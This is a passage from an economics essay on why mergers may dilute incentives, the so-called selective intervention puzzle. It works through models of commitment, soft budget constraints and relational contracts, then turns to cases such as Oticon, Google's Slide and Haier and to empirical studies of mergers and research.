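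Selling a division is another way to stop its managers from lobbying, but it works only in part, because a supplier with a long-standing customer also has reason to court the people who place the orders. The argument explains a limit on mergers only if lobbying is worse inside a firm than between firms. That seems likely where the head office can move money and jobs at will, but it does not follow from the argument alone.

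### Good intentions are not enough

Crémer argues that the problem can arise even with a benevolent owner, whereas many accounts of the puzzle blame a greedy owner who pockets the rewards he promised. A benevolent owner makes every decision in the interest of the people it affects, but his subordinates still work less hard because they can predict what he will decide.

The clearest case is Crémer's own model in *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995), where an agent works for a principal over two periods. Ability and hard work each make a good result in the first period more likely. A principal who sees only the result has to treat failure as a sign of low ability, so the agent works hard to avoid being judged that way. But a principal who can observe ability directly will want to keep a good agent even after a bad result.

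Suppose that keeping his position is worth 10 to an able manager, that he works hard only if he gains more than 2 by it, and that hard work raises his chance of a good result from 50 to 80 per cent. An outside customer drops any supplier who fails, so hard work is worth 30 per cent of 10, or 3, and the manager makes the effort. An owner with access to the division might have an even chance of discovering that the manager is able, and would then keep him whatever the result. Hard work now affects whether the manager keeps his position only half the time, so it is worth 1.5 to him and he stops making the effort. If the owner were certain to discover the manager's ability, hard work would be worth nothing to the manager.

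The owner could write into the contract that he will dismiss anyone who fails. But once a manager he knows to be good has failed, both of them would rather cancel that clause, and no one else has a reason to stop them. The manager has to consent to the new agreement, so it cannot hurt him. It harms the firm only because he could foresee it and so had less reason to fear dismissal. A customer at arm's length carries out the threat because he does not know enough to regret it. Cheaper information can therefore leave the owner worse off. In a 2009 follow-up, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, Crémer showed that reducing the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentives to reveal his private information.

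Grossman and Hart's theory does not depend on what the owner learns, so a real merger could suffer from both problems.

A funder who cannot refuse to rescue bad projects is in a similar position. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, started from János Kornai's work on socialist firms. Kornai, a Hungarian economist, found that managers ignored losses because they expected the state to cover them, and he called this a soft budget constraint. Most explanations had been political, such as the wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that ordinary profit-seeking could also produce soft budget constraints.

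In their model, an entrepreneur asks a bank for one unit of capital. She knows whether her project is good or poor, but the bank does not. A good project finishes in one period and makes a profit. A poor one has produced nothing by then and needs a second unit of capital to finish. The entrepreneur with a poor project gains personally if she completes it, but loses if the bank stops it halfway.

Suppose one unit is $1 million, and a completed poor project brings the bank $1.3 million after monitoring costs. No bank would knowingly fund such a project, because completing it costs $2 million. But a bank that has already spent the first million will spend the second, because finishing the project cuts its loss from $1 million to $700,000. Entrepreneurs with poor projects know this, so they apply along with those who have good ones.

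If the capital is instead divided between two banks with $1 million each, the bank that made the first loan has nothing left, so a rescue needs the other bank's money. The second bank cannot see how carefully the first has monitored the project, and it wants a share of the proceeds. The first bank then keeps less of what its monitoring earns, so it monitors less, and completing the project becomes less valuable. If that value falls below $1 million, nobody will pay to finish the project. Entrepreneurs with poor projects can foresee this and do not apply. Dividing the capital makes the threat to stop funding credible, even though neither bank is stricter than the single bank was.

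Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the contrast becomes sharper if the central funder cares about everyone's welfare and not only its own profit. It then also counts what the entrepreneur gains by finishing. If finishing were worth $900,000 to the bank and $200,000 to the entrepreneur, a profit-seeking bank would refuse the second million, but a benevolent funder would pay it. Williamson's forgiving head office reasons the same way.

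This discipline also discourages excellent projects that are slow, because small banks cannot fund a second period. Dewatripont and Maskin extended the model and found two possible outcomes. In one, banks are small and even capable entrepreneurs choose quick, moderately profitable projects. In the other, banks are large, and the profits from long-term projects outweigh the losses on poor ones. Everybody is better off in the second. They suggested that the second outcome resembled finance in Germany and Japan at the time, and the first resembled finance in Britain and the United States. A merged firm with ample funds may therefore waste money on hopeless projects and still do better than a market in which lenders stop funding projects too early.

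In Crémer's model, a state-owned firm competes with private ones and aims only at the public good. If it cannot commit in advance to a production policy, the public can end up worse off than with private firms alone. The difficulty in all of these models is that somebody can still act after others have made their choices, and agreement about goals does not remove it. This bears on the later question of an AI system whose parts share one goal.

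### Promises that the future enforces

In the models so far, the owner keeps his word only when it suits him at that moment. Real owners deal with the same managers year after year, and an owner who cheats them today may get less effort from them later. Grossman and Hart acknowledged in a footnote that reputation might help enforce informal agreements, but they doubted that it had any particular bearing on who should own what, since it could help separate firms as much as merged ones.

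Suppose that in every period of the worked example, the owner promises the manager the full saving and charges him an up-front fee of 0.5 for the position. The manager chooses an effort of 1, as an independent supplier would, and the fee gives the owner the whole surplus of 0.5. Once the saving exists, the owner can break his promise and keep half of it, a gain of 0.5. The manager then expects only half, so the surplus falls to 0.375 and the owner collects 0.125 less in every later period.

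Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. The stream of later losses is worth 0.125 × δ/(1 − δ) today, so the owner keeps his promise if

0.5 ≤ 0.125 × δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least 0.8. That corresponds to an interest rate of no more than 25 per cent a period. If a period is a year, most solvent firms should manage it.

Then one year the manager unexpectedly saves 3. Nobody expects this to happen again, so the owner's later losses are the same as before. But taking half now gains him 1.5, so he keeps his word only if the discount factor is at least 12/13 (about 0.92), which means an interest rate of at most about 8 per cent. An owner who can be trusted to pay ordinary bonuses may therefore still break his word after a rare large success. This is a problem for innovation, where a few large successes may have to pay for many failures.

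These thresholds assume that the two sides remain a merged firm after the owner breaks his promise. He could instead sell the plant back to the manager at a price that captures the supplier's future profits. Separation is worth 0.5 a period. If the gains from coordination are small, separation is a better fallback than keeping a division that gets only half its reward, and the owner then loses only those gains by breaking his promise. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which he keeps it.

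| Gain from coordination each period | Loss each period after a broken promise | Ordinary saving of 1 | Unexpected saving of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Promise never holds | Promise never holds |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.125 or more | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

With no gains from coordination, even the most patient owner will cheat, because he can go back to the market afterwards and lose nothing. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, proved this result in a more general form. They use the term "relational contract" for an informal agreement that lasts only as long as both sides value their future dealings. Inside a firm, such an agreement can survive only if

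largest promised bonus − smallest promised bonus ≤ (S − F)/r.

Here S is the surplus per period while the agreement lasts, F is the surplus under the best arrangement available without it, and r is the interest rate per period. The gap between the largest and smallest bonuses matters, not just the largest bonus, because the parties can divide the temptation to cheat between them. They could replace bonuses between 0 and 10 with payments between −5 and +5, so that the manager pays the owner in bad years. Each would then have 5 to gain by cheating, but the total would still be 10.

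A firm that copies the market produces the market's surplus, so S is no greater than F and the right-hand side cannot be positive. But the copied rewards must vary with results to motivate anyone, so the left-hand side is positive. The condition therefore fails at every interest rate. Baker and colleagues describe this as a first step towards a formal basis for Williamson's claim that selective intervention is impossible.

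They also answered the doubt in Grossman and Hart's footnote. In a simple example, a part is worth 12 to the buyer in a good year and 8 in an ordinary one, and always worth 4 elsewhere. The buyer has promised to pay 10 in good years and 6 in ordinary ones. If he owns the supplier's plant, he can take the part and pay nothing, so the total temptation is the gap of 4 between the two payments. If the supplier owns the plant, a buyer who breaks his promise still has to negotiate for the part, and with equal bargaining power he would pay 8 in a good year and 6 in an ordinary one. He would gain 2 by cheating in a good year and nothing in an ordinary one, so the total temptation is only 2, and the same promise is easier to keep between separate firms.

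The advantage can be reversed. If the part is always worth 12 to the buyer but its value elsewhere varies between 2 and 6, the negotiated price varies between 7 and 9. If separate firms agreed to a steady price of 8, each would be tempted to break the agreement whenever the negotiated price moved in its favour. In a merged firm the payment never varies, so there is nothing to renege on. Baker and colleagues conclude that mergers suit trades with volatile prices, and that performance pay will be smaller in firms than in otherwise equivalent markets. The second prediction is another case of incentive dilution, which arises here because an owner cannot credibly promise more.

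Despite this result, a companion paper, *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001), shows that "selective intervention can sometimes work". Suppose one of a supplier's tasks adds 3 to the part's value for the buyer but only 1 to its value elsewhere. With equal bargaining power, the supplier would receive 2 for the task on the market, so he would do too little of it. A patient owner who can be relied on to pay 3 gets more of the task done, and the extra surplus makes the owner's promise believable. The firm has to improve on the market's rewards, because selective intervention fails when the firm tries only to reproduce them.

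The model so far has one owner and one manager. If the owner instead has ten identical divisions, and all ten managers stop trusting him once he cheats any of them, he might as well cheat them all at once. In an ordinary year the threshold stays at 0.8, because his gain and his later losses are both ten times as large. In a year when one division has the unexpected success, however, he would gain 6 and then lose 1.25 every period, so he keeps his promises if δ is at least 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a single division. On this arithmetic a large firm can keep its promises about rare successes better than a small one, which is the opposite of what would solve the puzzle. The result depends on the other nine managers learning that the owner has cheated. Manipulated accounts make that hard, so Riordan's problem and this one may make each other worse.

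### Whether a cleverer contract could replace ownership

Grossman and Hart's model assumes that the parties cannot describe future decisions in a contract, yet their managers foresee the payoffs well enough to invest sensibly. This raises the question of why the managers cannot design a contract around those payoffs, which Grossman and Hart address in a long footnote. They argue that each future situation calls for its own set of activities, involving different machines, for example. A manager can estimate reasonably well what the typical situation is worth to him without going through them all, but a contract would have to specify the activities for every one, which would cost too much.

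Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged that reply in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). They argued that the parties do not need to describe the activities in advance if they know the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The contract can leave the description blank and set out a procedure for filling it in later.

Suppose both sides know that next year's part will cost the seller either 3 or 5, but cannot yet say what the part will be. When the time comes, the seller describes it and reports his cost. The buyer, who also knows the cost by then, may challenge the report. A challenged seller pays a fine and must choose between two offers, one that a truthful seller would prefer and one that a liar would prefer. If his choice shows that he told the truth, the buyer pays a fine for challenging him wrongly. With suitable fines, the seller reports honestly and the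 buyer never challenges him. The parties do as well as they could have by describing the part at the start. If such procedures work, the parties' inability to describe the future does not explain why it would matter who owns the plant.

Oliver Hart and John Moore replied the same year that the fines may not be believable. They deter lying only if the parties would carry out the procedure after a challenge, and the procedure may then require an outcome that both dislike, such as abandoning a profitable trade. If each expects that they would agree on something else instead, the fines no longer deter lying. Hart and Moore showed that when the parties cannot rule out renegotiation and the product has very many possible versions, even the best contract may achieve hardly more than no contract. In 2012 Philippe Aghion and four colleagues added that such procedures can also fail if each side is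 even slightly unsure of what the other knows.

The reply preserves Grossman and Hart's conclusion but adds an assumption. Besides having poor foresight, the parties must be unable to rule out a later deal that both would prefer. This is reasonable where courts enforce any change that both sides have signed. Crémer's 1995 model and Dewatripont and Maskin's relied on renegotiation from the start. The 1999 challenge leaves these two models largely unaffected, because a contract could easily describe the dismissal of a manager or the refusal of a second loan.

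### What the models leave unmeasured

Each of these models shows that, under its stated assumptions, people who understand their situation can end up worse off under one owner than under two. The puzzle appears to prove that this cannot happen, but its assumption that behaviour stays the same after the merger fails in these models.

The loss from a merger depends on the share of his savings that the manager expects to keep, which the models do not determine. In the worked example, a manager who expects to keep a share k chooses an effort of k, and the merger destroys (1 − k)²/2. If he expects to keep nine-tenths, the loss is 0.005, or 1 per cent of what an independent supplier creates. If he expects half, it is 25 per cent, and if he expects nothing, 100 per cent. Mild dilution does little damage because the last bit of effort was barely worth making. A small gain could therefore justify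 a merger when k is near one, but only a very large gain could when k is near zero. The formula also depends on an assumed cost of effort. Grossman and Hart conceded that parts of their theory lacked "quantitative completeness", which is why they turned to the insurance industry for an application.

Crémer considers all the mechanisms logically consistent and often compatible with one another, so we can't choose among them by logic alone, and more than one could operate in the same firm. They call for different remedies, however. Having an independent accountant calculate the division's profit would solve the problem of Riordan's manipulating owner, but it wouldn't help Dewatripont and Maskin's bank, which funds the bad project because it has accurate figures. Withholding reports from the head office might restore the threat in Crémer's model, but it would also make it easier for a manager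 to wear out the owner's machines unnoticed.

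## Case reports of markets inside organisations

Several organisations have tried to run parts of themselves as independent businesses. Reports of these attempts can show that the mechanisms in the models occur in practice, but not how often, because writers choose cases for their interest. The reports also rarely show how the same people would have done in a separate firm. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* adds that companies are reluctant to admit difficulties that outsiders might blame on bad management. But a company whose scheme is going well has good reason to advertise it.

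### Contractors inside the factory

Around 1900, some manufacturers in New England left production to contractors who worked inside the factory. The manufacturer supplied the floor space, machinery, raw materials and working capital, and sold the finished goods. Each contractor hired his own workers and received an agreed price per piece, so he kept whatever he saved on labour. Williamson regards this as an early attempt at his four-rule acquisition. The main difference was that the manufacturer could replace a contractor only when his contract came up for renewal.

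The contractors took poor care of the machines, which belonged to the company. They looked for ways to save labour, which they paid for, but gave less attention to saving materials, which they did not pay for. They also held back improvements until they had signed a new contract. Suppose a contractor receives $10 a piece and, a month before renewal, finds a way to save $2 a piece. If he uses it at once, the company may notice and offer him $8 next time, leaving him with one month's gain. If he waits until he has signed again at $10, he keeps the saving for the whole term.

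The contractors had reason to be cautious, because owners who thought a contractor was earning too much compared with them did try to recover the money at renewal. The company could use its power to override only every few years or so, but having that power was enough to distort behaviour. Williamson writes that these faults "presumably" ended the system, so he is guessing at the cause. He notes that traces of it survive in construction, where the parties contract for one project at a time.

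### Rewards that the rest of the organisation would not accept

In late 1980 Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in the United States, bought Houston Oil and Minerals, a company known for aggressive exploration. Tenneco had almost 100,000 employees and Houston had 1,200. To keep Houston's experienced explorers, Tenneco agreed to run the company intact as an independent subsidiary. It also offered the explorers salaries, bonuses and benefits that its other employees did not receive.

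Tenneco was slow to settle the details of the package, and the special treatment did not last. Its vice president for administration explained that the company had to "ensure internal equity and apply the same standard of compensation to everyone". By October 1981 Houston had lost 34 per cent of its managers, 25 per cent of its explorationists and 19 per cent of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a separate unit. Williamson mainly blames offers from independent producers, who gave explorers share options, bonuses and royalties on the oil they found.

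The pressure on Tenneco came from having to treat 100,000 other people fairly, so this could have happened without any greed. Williamson gave that pressure as one reason to doubt that a firm would reward innovation in full. The figures would be more informative if compared with departure rates at independent oil companies in the same year. Oil prices were close to a record high and explorers were in demand, so Houston might have lost many of them anyway. But an independent Houston could have offered its own royalties without worrying about anyone else's pay.

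Branko Horvat, a Yugoslav economist, described a socialist enterprise that abandoned a bonus scheme because results improved more than expected. The enterprise's computer centre could not cover its costs, and the enterprise's council agreed that the centre's staff would share in any improvement or decline in its results compared with previous years. Nobody expected much improvement, and the sums at stake were modest. Then an exceptionally capable new manager took over, and the centre's results improved enormously. The council declared the scheme inapplicable and distributed the surplus as it saw fit. Its members explained that they had not known the centre could do so well, and that "it cannot be tolerated that they should earn more than others". The centre went back to making losses.

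This closely resembles the worked example in which an owner keeps his word about ordinary bonuses but breaks it after an unexpectedly large saving. The council, however, acted because it objected to the inequality, not to enrich an owner. The case is more persuasive than Tenneco's because results rose under the scheme and fell after the council cancelled it. Still, the scheme and the new manager both contributed to the rise, and one incident is not enough to separate their effects.

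Other companies seem to have foreseen such trouble and avoided full acquisitions. When General Motors bought 11 per cent of a small technology company called Teknowledge in 1984, it explained that if it bought the whole company, "we would kill the goose that laid the golden egg". *Business Week* counted 140 arrangements of this kind in 1983, up from 30 in 1980.

Williamson reads the history of car dealerships in the same way. Most customers wanted to trade in an old car, so most sales involved bargaining over its value. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for many years, thought managers in large firms lacked the knack for trading. Williamson argues instead that a salesman employed by the manufacturer would lack the high-powered incentives of a dealer who owned his business. Decisions like these show what executives expected after a merger, though the executives could have been wrong.

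### Oticon's spaghetti organisation

Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, went much further than Tenneco and tried to turn its whole headquarters into something like a market. Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, the working paper behind an article he published in 2003, examined why it later drew back. Oticon's market share had fallen from 15 per cent in 1979 to 7 per cent by the end of 1987. Lars Kolind became chief executive in 1988 and began by cutting costs, with virtually every expense needing his approval. In August 1991 he abolished the departments and introduced what he called the spaghetti organisation. It worked as follows:

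1. Any employee could propose a project. A committee of Kolind and three other managers approved it if it fell within Oticon's business and would earn a positive return over three years at a discount rate of 30 per cent.
2. The project's leader recruited staff through an electronic noticeboard, in competition with other leaders, and negotiated their pay.
3. Employees chose their own projects and could join as many as they liked. At first Kolind required everyone to have at least three jobs, two of them outside their main field.
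4. Every three months, the project team met the committee for a review.

Oticon's financial test used a high discount rate of 30 per cent, so a project that cost 1 million kroner had to bring in about 2.2 million if all the money arrived after three years. Oticon also linked pay to measured performance and invited employees to buy shares, with a limit of 6,000 kroner (about $800) for each shop-floor worker and 50,000 for each manager. It had no internal prices, so a project did not have to pay for the people it took from another.

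By 1993 the company had introduced 15 new products, after introducing none in the last years of the old organisation, and had halved the time it took to develop a product. Its profit margin rose from 1.8 per cent in 1991 to 17.9 per cent in 1994.

| | 1990 | 1991 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million kroner) | 455 | 477 | 661 | 750 | 940 | 1,087 | 1,884 |
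| Profit margin (per cent) | 3.7 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 17.9 | 12.4 | 12.8 | 17.9 |

The internal market explains only part of the company's recovery. MultiFocus, the hearing aid that insiders say saved the company, came out in 1991, the year the new organisation began, so much of the work on it was probably done earlier. Several later products drew on projects that the old organisation had started and then shelved, some as early as 1979. Reviving them was an achievement, but a new chief executive might have done it without abolishing departments.

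The committee kept the power to stop a project or move its staff at any time, and often used it. It intervened because technology had changed, a project had gone in an unexpected direction, or an idea no longer looked good. Foss found little sign that it was punishing lazy teams. The committee did not publish general plans because it expected them to go out of date. Kolind seems to have believed that he and his colleagues often knew better than a project's own team whether the project would succeed.

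Managers may often have been right to interrupt projects, but employees could not count on finishing what they had started. In 1995 their frustration led to a large meeting titled "Take shots at top management!". They complained that managers interrupted projects for no clear reason and that the company was much better at starting projects than completing them.

Oticon began its retreat in 1996, when it grouped its projects under three business teams and replaced the committee with two new bodies. Senior managers now proposed most projects, appointed the project leaders and restricted the leaders' freedom to negotiate pay. The electronic noticeboard disappeared. In return, management adopted a stated policy of not stopping projects once it had approved them. It kept to this policy partly by investigating ideas more carefully before approving them, so that it would have fewer reasons to change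 its mind.

Employees therefore had less freedom than before, but they could rely more on what remained. Kolind and his committee had never committed themselves to not intervening. They had talked a great deal about delegation and free market forces, but regarded intervention as a normal part of running a flexible company. The early years are thus evidence that unpredictable overrides discourage people, but not evidence about whether a firm could keep a promise to abstain. The later policy suggests that it could keep a narrow one.

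Foss argues that adding layers of management may have made that promise easier to keep. A chief executive several layers away from a project knows less about it and so is less tempted to step in, much as Crémer's distant customer knows too little to forgive. The executive would also have to overrule the managers in between, which may do him more harm than upsetting one team.

Foss attributes the retreat mainly to meddling, but his paper contains several other explanations. The strongest is poor coordination. About 70 projects were running at any time, and Oticon kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest. Nobody added up the hours that employees had promised to different projects. People took on more than they could do, or left projects halfway through for more attractive ones, so project leaders could not be sure of finishing even if the committee left them alone. Foss thinks Oticon could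 have solved this with a simple rule, such as a limit of two projects per person, without a major reorganisation. That may be so, but somebody would have had to enforce the rule, and it would have limited the free choice that Kolind had advertised.

The competition also led some teams to withhold knowledge from rival projects, and it led project groups to lobby the committee for high priority, as Milgrom and Roberts would predict. Foss thought each problem was small but acknowledged that together they might have been costly.

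The failure of the pay system could even reverse his argument. Oticon's original scheme measured each employee's performance on several scales, but managers soon dropped it for a simpler one that relied more on their judgement. The shares were too small a stake to replace the original scheme. If bonuses and shares did not give teams enough reason to make good choices, managers had to supervise the teams directly. On this account, weak incentives led managers to meddle, which weakened the incentives further.

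Kolind was also spending more of his time on companies that Oticon had bought, and the system may have depended on his skill at holding it together. Alternatively, the system may have been useful only for a while. Jackson Nickerson and Todd Zenger argue that a firm can gain by switching back and forth between centralised and decentralised forms, because neither produces quite the desired results. The spaghetti organisation might have broken up complacent departments and released a backlog of ideas, and then begun to do more harm than good. Oticon's profits are consistent with this, since its margin in 1999 was again as high as in 1994.

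The surviving evidence is too weak to choose among these explanations. Few of the original employees were still at Oticon when Foss did his research, so he relied mainly on documents and on other people's studies, especially Pernille Eskerod's work on how the projects ran. He interviewed Kolind and the personnel manager in 2000, and he says he set out to develop one interpretation. The sources establish that the interventions happened and that employees resented them, but not whether that resentment caused the reorganisation. Foss has since taken a more favourable view of intervention, after a survey with colleagues that *More on Selective Intervention* describes.

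### Google's autonomous units

Google made a promise of autonomy as ambitious as Oticon's, but to companies it had bought. *Google Tries Selective Intervention?* (Klein, 2010) quoted a report in the technology publication TechCrunch that the new "autonomous units" would run like start-ups, with "almost no approvals needed from HQ". Google would provide legal services, office space and travel arrangements, and leave the rest to them. Klein, an economist who writes on the theory of the firm, saw this as an attempt to solve Williamson's problem. The economist Scott Masten commented under the post, "This time will be different. We promise." Insiders doubted that the plan would work.

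One of the units was Slide, which made social games and applications. Google had bought it in August 2010 for an estimated $182 million, plus $46 million in bonuses to keep its staff, according to *Google shuts down Slide, Max Levchin departs* (Los Angeles Times, 2011). *Google exec talks acquisitions* (Primack, 2011) reports an interview in which Marissa Mayer, a Google vice president, named Slide and said Google would "buy a company and leave it very independent", as it had done with YouTube.

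Slide used that independence to develop its own messaging and photo-sharing applications while other Google engineers were building Google+, a social network. It released them for Apple's iPhone, not for Google's competing Android system. In August 2011, about a year after the purchase and a week after Slide opened its latest photo application to the public, Google closed the unit. Its founder, Max Levchin, left, and most of its 125 employees moved to other teams.

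*Google Deadpools Slide Social Software Unit* (Boulton, 2011) attributes the closure to a change of chief executive. Eric Schmidt ran Google when it bought Slide, and Larry Page ran it when Slide closed. Page wanted to concentrate on fewer products and had already ended Google Health and Google Labs. He was not opposed to autonomy as such. In January 2011, *Larry Page to move Google to a confederacy* (Weintraub, 2011) had reported plans to give groups within the company more of it. But the autonomy was Google's to grant, and a new chief executive could weigh it against other aims.

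Slide gave a simpler reason for the closure in its own announcement, saying that many of its products had lost users or never caught on. Investors also stop funding unsuccessful start-ups, so if Slide would have failed on its own, the closure is not evidence against selective intervention. An independent Slide could have looked for another backer, though. The reports do not show that its staff worked less hard because they feared Page, so the case illustrates the power to override better than it illustrates incentive dilution. YouTube is a counterexample from Google's own list, since it received a similar promise and became one of the most popular sites on the internet.

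Page tried again in 2015 by creating Alphabet, a holding company that put Google's more experimental projects in businesses separate from the search engine. According to The Information, Page thought these could flourish away from Google's bureaucracy. But Alphabet kept the power to reverse such separations. Bastone's *Google Swallows Another Alphabet Unit* reports that Alphabet later moved one of the businesses, Jigsaw, back into Google.

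### Haier's micro-enterprises

The strongest apparent success is Haier, a Chinese company that makes refrigerators, washing machines and other appliances. Its chairman, Zhang Ruimin, began developing a system he called Rendanheyi in 2005, and in 2014 he divided the company into "micro-enterprises", typically of six to eight people. *Management Innovation Made in China* (Frynas, Mol and Mellahi, 2018) reports that the head of each unit owns a small share of it and makes all decisions on contracts, budgets and recruitment without needing headquarters' approval. Pay depends entirely on performance. A unit can buy from outside suppliers, and Haier encourages it to find outside investors.

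On paper, Haier's system is closer to a real market than anything at Oticon. Haier also cut 10,000 management jobs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Leading to Become Obsolete*. This removed many of the people who might have interfered. Foss predicted that flat organisations would suffer more from meddling, because top managers could see more of the work. Haier's many units may instead reduce meddling, since no chairman could closely follow more than a thousand of them.

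Much of what Frynas and colleagues report about this autonomy comes from interviews with senior executives, the heads of micro-enterprises and the company's advisers, who all had some stake in the system's reputation. Luo, Van de Ven and colleagues give a less flattering picture in *Transitioning from a hierarchical product organization to an open platform organization*. They do not name the company, but their description fits Haier. They describe an appliance maker from eastern China, founded in the 1980s, with about 60,000 employees, which set out in 2014 to turn its departments into micro-enterprises and had 1,125 of them by the end of 2015. The researchers interviewed 18 people at different levels in early 2015 and later received 286 replies to a survey the company posted on its intranet for more than 10,000 employees.

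They concluded that the units were "only half-way in becoming self-governing". The units dealt directly with customers and took control of their daily operations, but strategy and accounting remained with the "platforms", larger groups that provided services to them. If the accounts do stay outside the units, Riordan's problem of an owner who calculates the reward remains. The company also judged each unit partly on how well its goals matched those of the whole organisation, so senior managers could influence a unit's score even when it was selling well.

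Two interviews suggest that the rewards and penalties were softer than in a market. One person said the company did not dare to pay ten million yuan to a worker who had been earning ten thousand, even if the worker had earned it. Horvat's council had the same difficulty rewarding a large success. The other said the company would not disband a micro-enterprise for failing to make a profit within a few months. A good investor would also be that patient, but the speaker added that the units followed from the company's main strategy and "must succeed", and that platform managers were trying hard to help the unprofitable ones. People in a unit who hear this have reason to expect a rescue, as in Dewatripont and Maskin's account of soft budget constraints.

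Staying close to the parent also had benefits. One interviewee said that units had contracts with each other and could in principle take disputes to court, but that talking was quicker because everyone worked on the same site. Another complained that his unit had to compete with others for a shared sales channel because it could not afford its own. One would expect these gains and frictions from common ownership, and they show why a unit might accept less than full independence.

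The interviews took place within about a year of the 2014 reorganisation, so some of these limits may since have disappeared. But headquarters has kept its greatest power, to redraw the whole system. Zhang introduced self-managing teams of 10 to 20 people in 2010, then replaced them in 2014 because he thought they were too closed to outsiders and because their members still received a basic salary. By 2019, Haier was organising micro-enterprises into communities around themes such as food and clothing, as *Haier's ecosystem revolution* (Jacobides and Duke, 2019) describes. Zhang's stated aim in 2014 was to increase autonomy, but people who build a business inside Haier must still allow for another reorganisation that they do not control.

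The units' performance is hard to establish because Haier did not give Luo and colleagues records of it. In 2015 the company's revenue fell by 6.8 per cent and its profit rose by 18.9 per cent, while a comparable Chinese firm lost a third of its revenue and 16.5 per cent of its profit. Luo and colleagues thought the new organisation probably contributed to Haier's result. A comparison with one rival over one year is weak evidence for this, and the study gives two very different figures for Haier's 2015 revenue. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy noted that the changes had taken hold more strongly in some of Haier's businesses than in others.

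Admirers of Haier's system prefer to describe individual units, and a favourite is Thunderobot, which launched its first gaming laptop in December 2013. Corporate Rebels, a group that promotes such ways of working, reports that Thunderobot's revenue passed $100 million in 2017 and that it listed its shares on a Chinese exchange. This shows that a new business can thrive with Haier's help, but a company with over a thousand units will have some successes under almost any system, and the failed units get less attention.

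Foss points out that a firm can hand over decision rights for good only by transferring ownership. Haier has partly done this. It still holds a majority of some micro-enterprises but not of others, and Frynas and colleagues found that it was requiring its own stakes to shrink over time. Outside shareholders, including those who buy in through a listing, make it harder for headquarters to adjust a unit's accounts or take back a promised reward. They also make the unit less a part of Haier, so its success is weaker evidence of whether a firm can leave its own divisions alone.

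## Statistical studies of mergers, research and headquarters intervention

Economists with records of many firms can estimate how a company would have done without a merger, which case reports rarely show. They follow companies whose mergers fell through, or compare owned and independent units that do the same job.

### Inventors before and after a merger

Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, studied research because a head office finds it hard to judge. The people working on a novel project know far more about its prospects than their superiors. If the head office might move their money to another division, they have reason to make the project look better than it is. Senior managers who know this may not start such projects. Seru therefore expected companies that actively move money between divisions to do less original research.

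He measured originality by the average number of citations a company's patents received from later patents. Conglomerates, companies with businesses in several industries, produced less original research if they moved more money among their businesses. But that could reflect which companies they had bought, since a firm that has just had its one big idea will become less original whoever owns it.

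Seru therefore compared the targets of completed friendly mergers with targets whose friendly mergers had failed. He read news reports about each failed deal and kept only the deals that seemed to have collapsed for reasons unrelated to research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. He then compared how the two groups changed. Suppose citations per patent fell from 10 to 3 in the acquired companies and from 10 to 9 in the others. The estimated effect of the merger would be the difference between the two falls, a drop of 6, or 60 per cent.

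Seru's actual estimate was also about 60 per cent. The fall occurred only in mergers that took the buyer into a new line of business, and it was larger if the buyer already moved money actively among its divisions. Companies left independent did not appear to work harder after failed mergers between similar businesses, so Seru argues that extra effort after a failed deal does not explain the result.

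He also traced individual inventors. Many left after the mergers, but inventors left companies with failed mergers at a similar rate. Most of the fall came from inventors who stayed, and the impact of an average inventor's work dropped by more than half.

These results fit incentive dilution well, but they do not show that the buyers lost money. Seru found no difference between the groups in market value or accounting performance. The buyers also formed more alliances and joint ventures after the mergers, and such cases account for about 40 per cent of the fall. Some buyers may have decided that original research was better done outside the firm.

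Koh, Wang and You (2020) made a similar comparison in *The Bright Side of Diversification* but followed buyers as well as targets. Over the three years after a merger, acquired companies did worse than the targets of withdrawn deals by about four patents a year. But buyers that completed their deals gained nearly 18 patents a year compared with buyers that withdrew. They still gained when Koh and colleagues excluded patents from the newly acquired divisions.

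Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to knowledge that divisions share with each other but separate companies would keep secret. In a wider sample from 1984 to 2007, they compared firms at the 25th and 75th percentiles of research spending. The higher spending was associated with 143 per cent more patents among conglomerates, but only 71 per cent more among single-business firms. Conglomerates did especially well if their divisions worked on related technologies or a senior executive coordinated their research.

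The selective intervention puzzle concerns the joint profit of both units. On these averages, the two companies together had a net gain of about 14 patents a year. An owner who disrupts the target's laboratories to help his own is still intervening selectively if the gain exceeds the loss. Seru's result therefore shows that the acquired unit changed, which is unnecessary under the first step of the puzzle, but it does not show that the merged firm was worse off. Patents are also a poor measure of profit.

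### Who stops a bad project

Much original research fails, so companies have to decide when to give up on a project. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, compared how large and small companies made that decision for 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Trials cost more with each phase. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe, Phase II tests whether it works, and Phase III tests it on up to several thousand patients.

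Let p be the chance that a Phase II trial succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial, and A what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. The company should continue if

pX − I ≥ A.

A manager whose job depends on this one drug also counts the personal benefit b of keeping the project alive, so he continues if

pX − I + b ≥ A.

With invented values of $200 million for X, $23.5 million for I and $1.5 million for A, the company should continue if the chance of success is at least 12.5 per cent. If staying in business is worth $10 million to the manager, he will continue even at 7.5 per cent. A senior manager at a large company should be stricter, because he has several drugs to choose from and no special attachment to any of them.

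Guedj and Scharfstein classified companies with revenues below $30 million as early-stage and the rest as mature. The table divides the early-stage companies by whether they had more or less than $30 million in cash. The counts for these two groups follow from the published percentages.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage, little cash | Early-stage, ample cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
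| Reached Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
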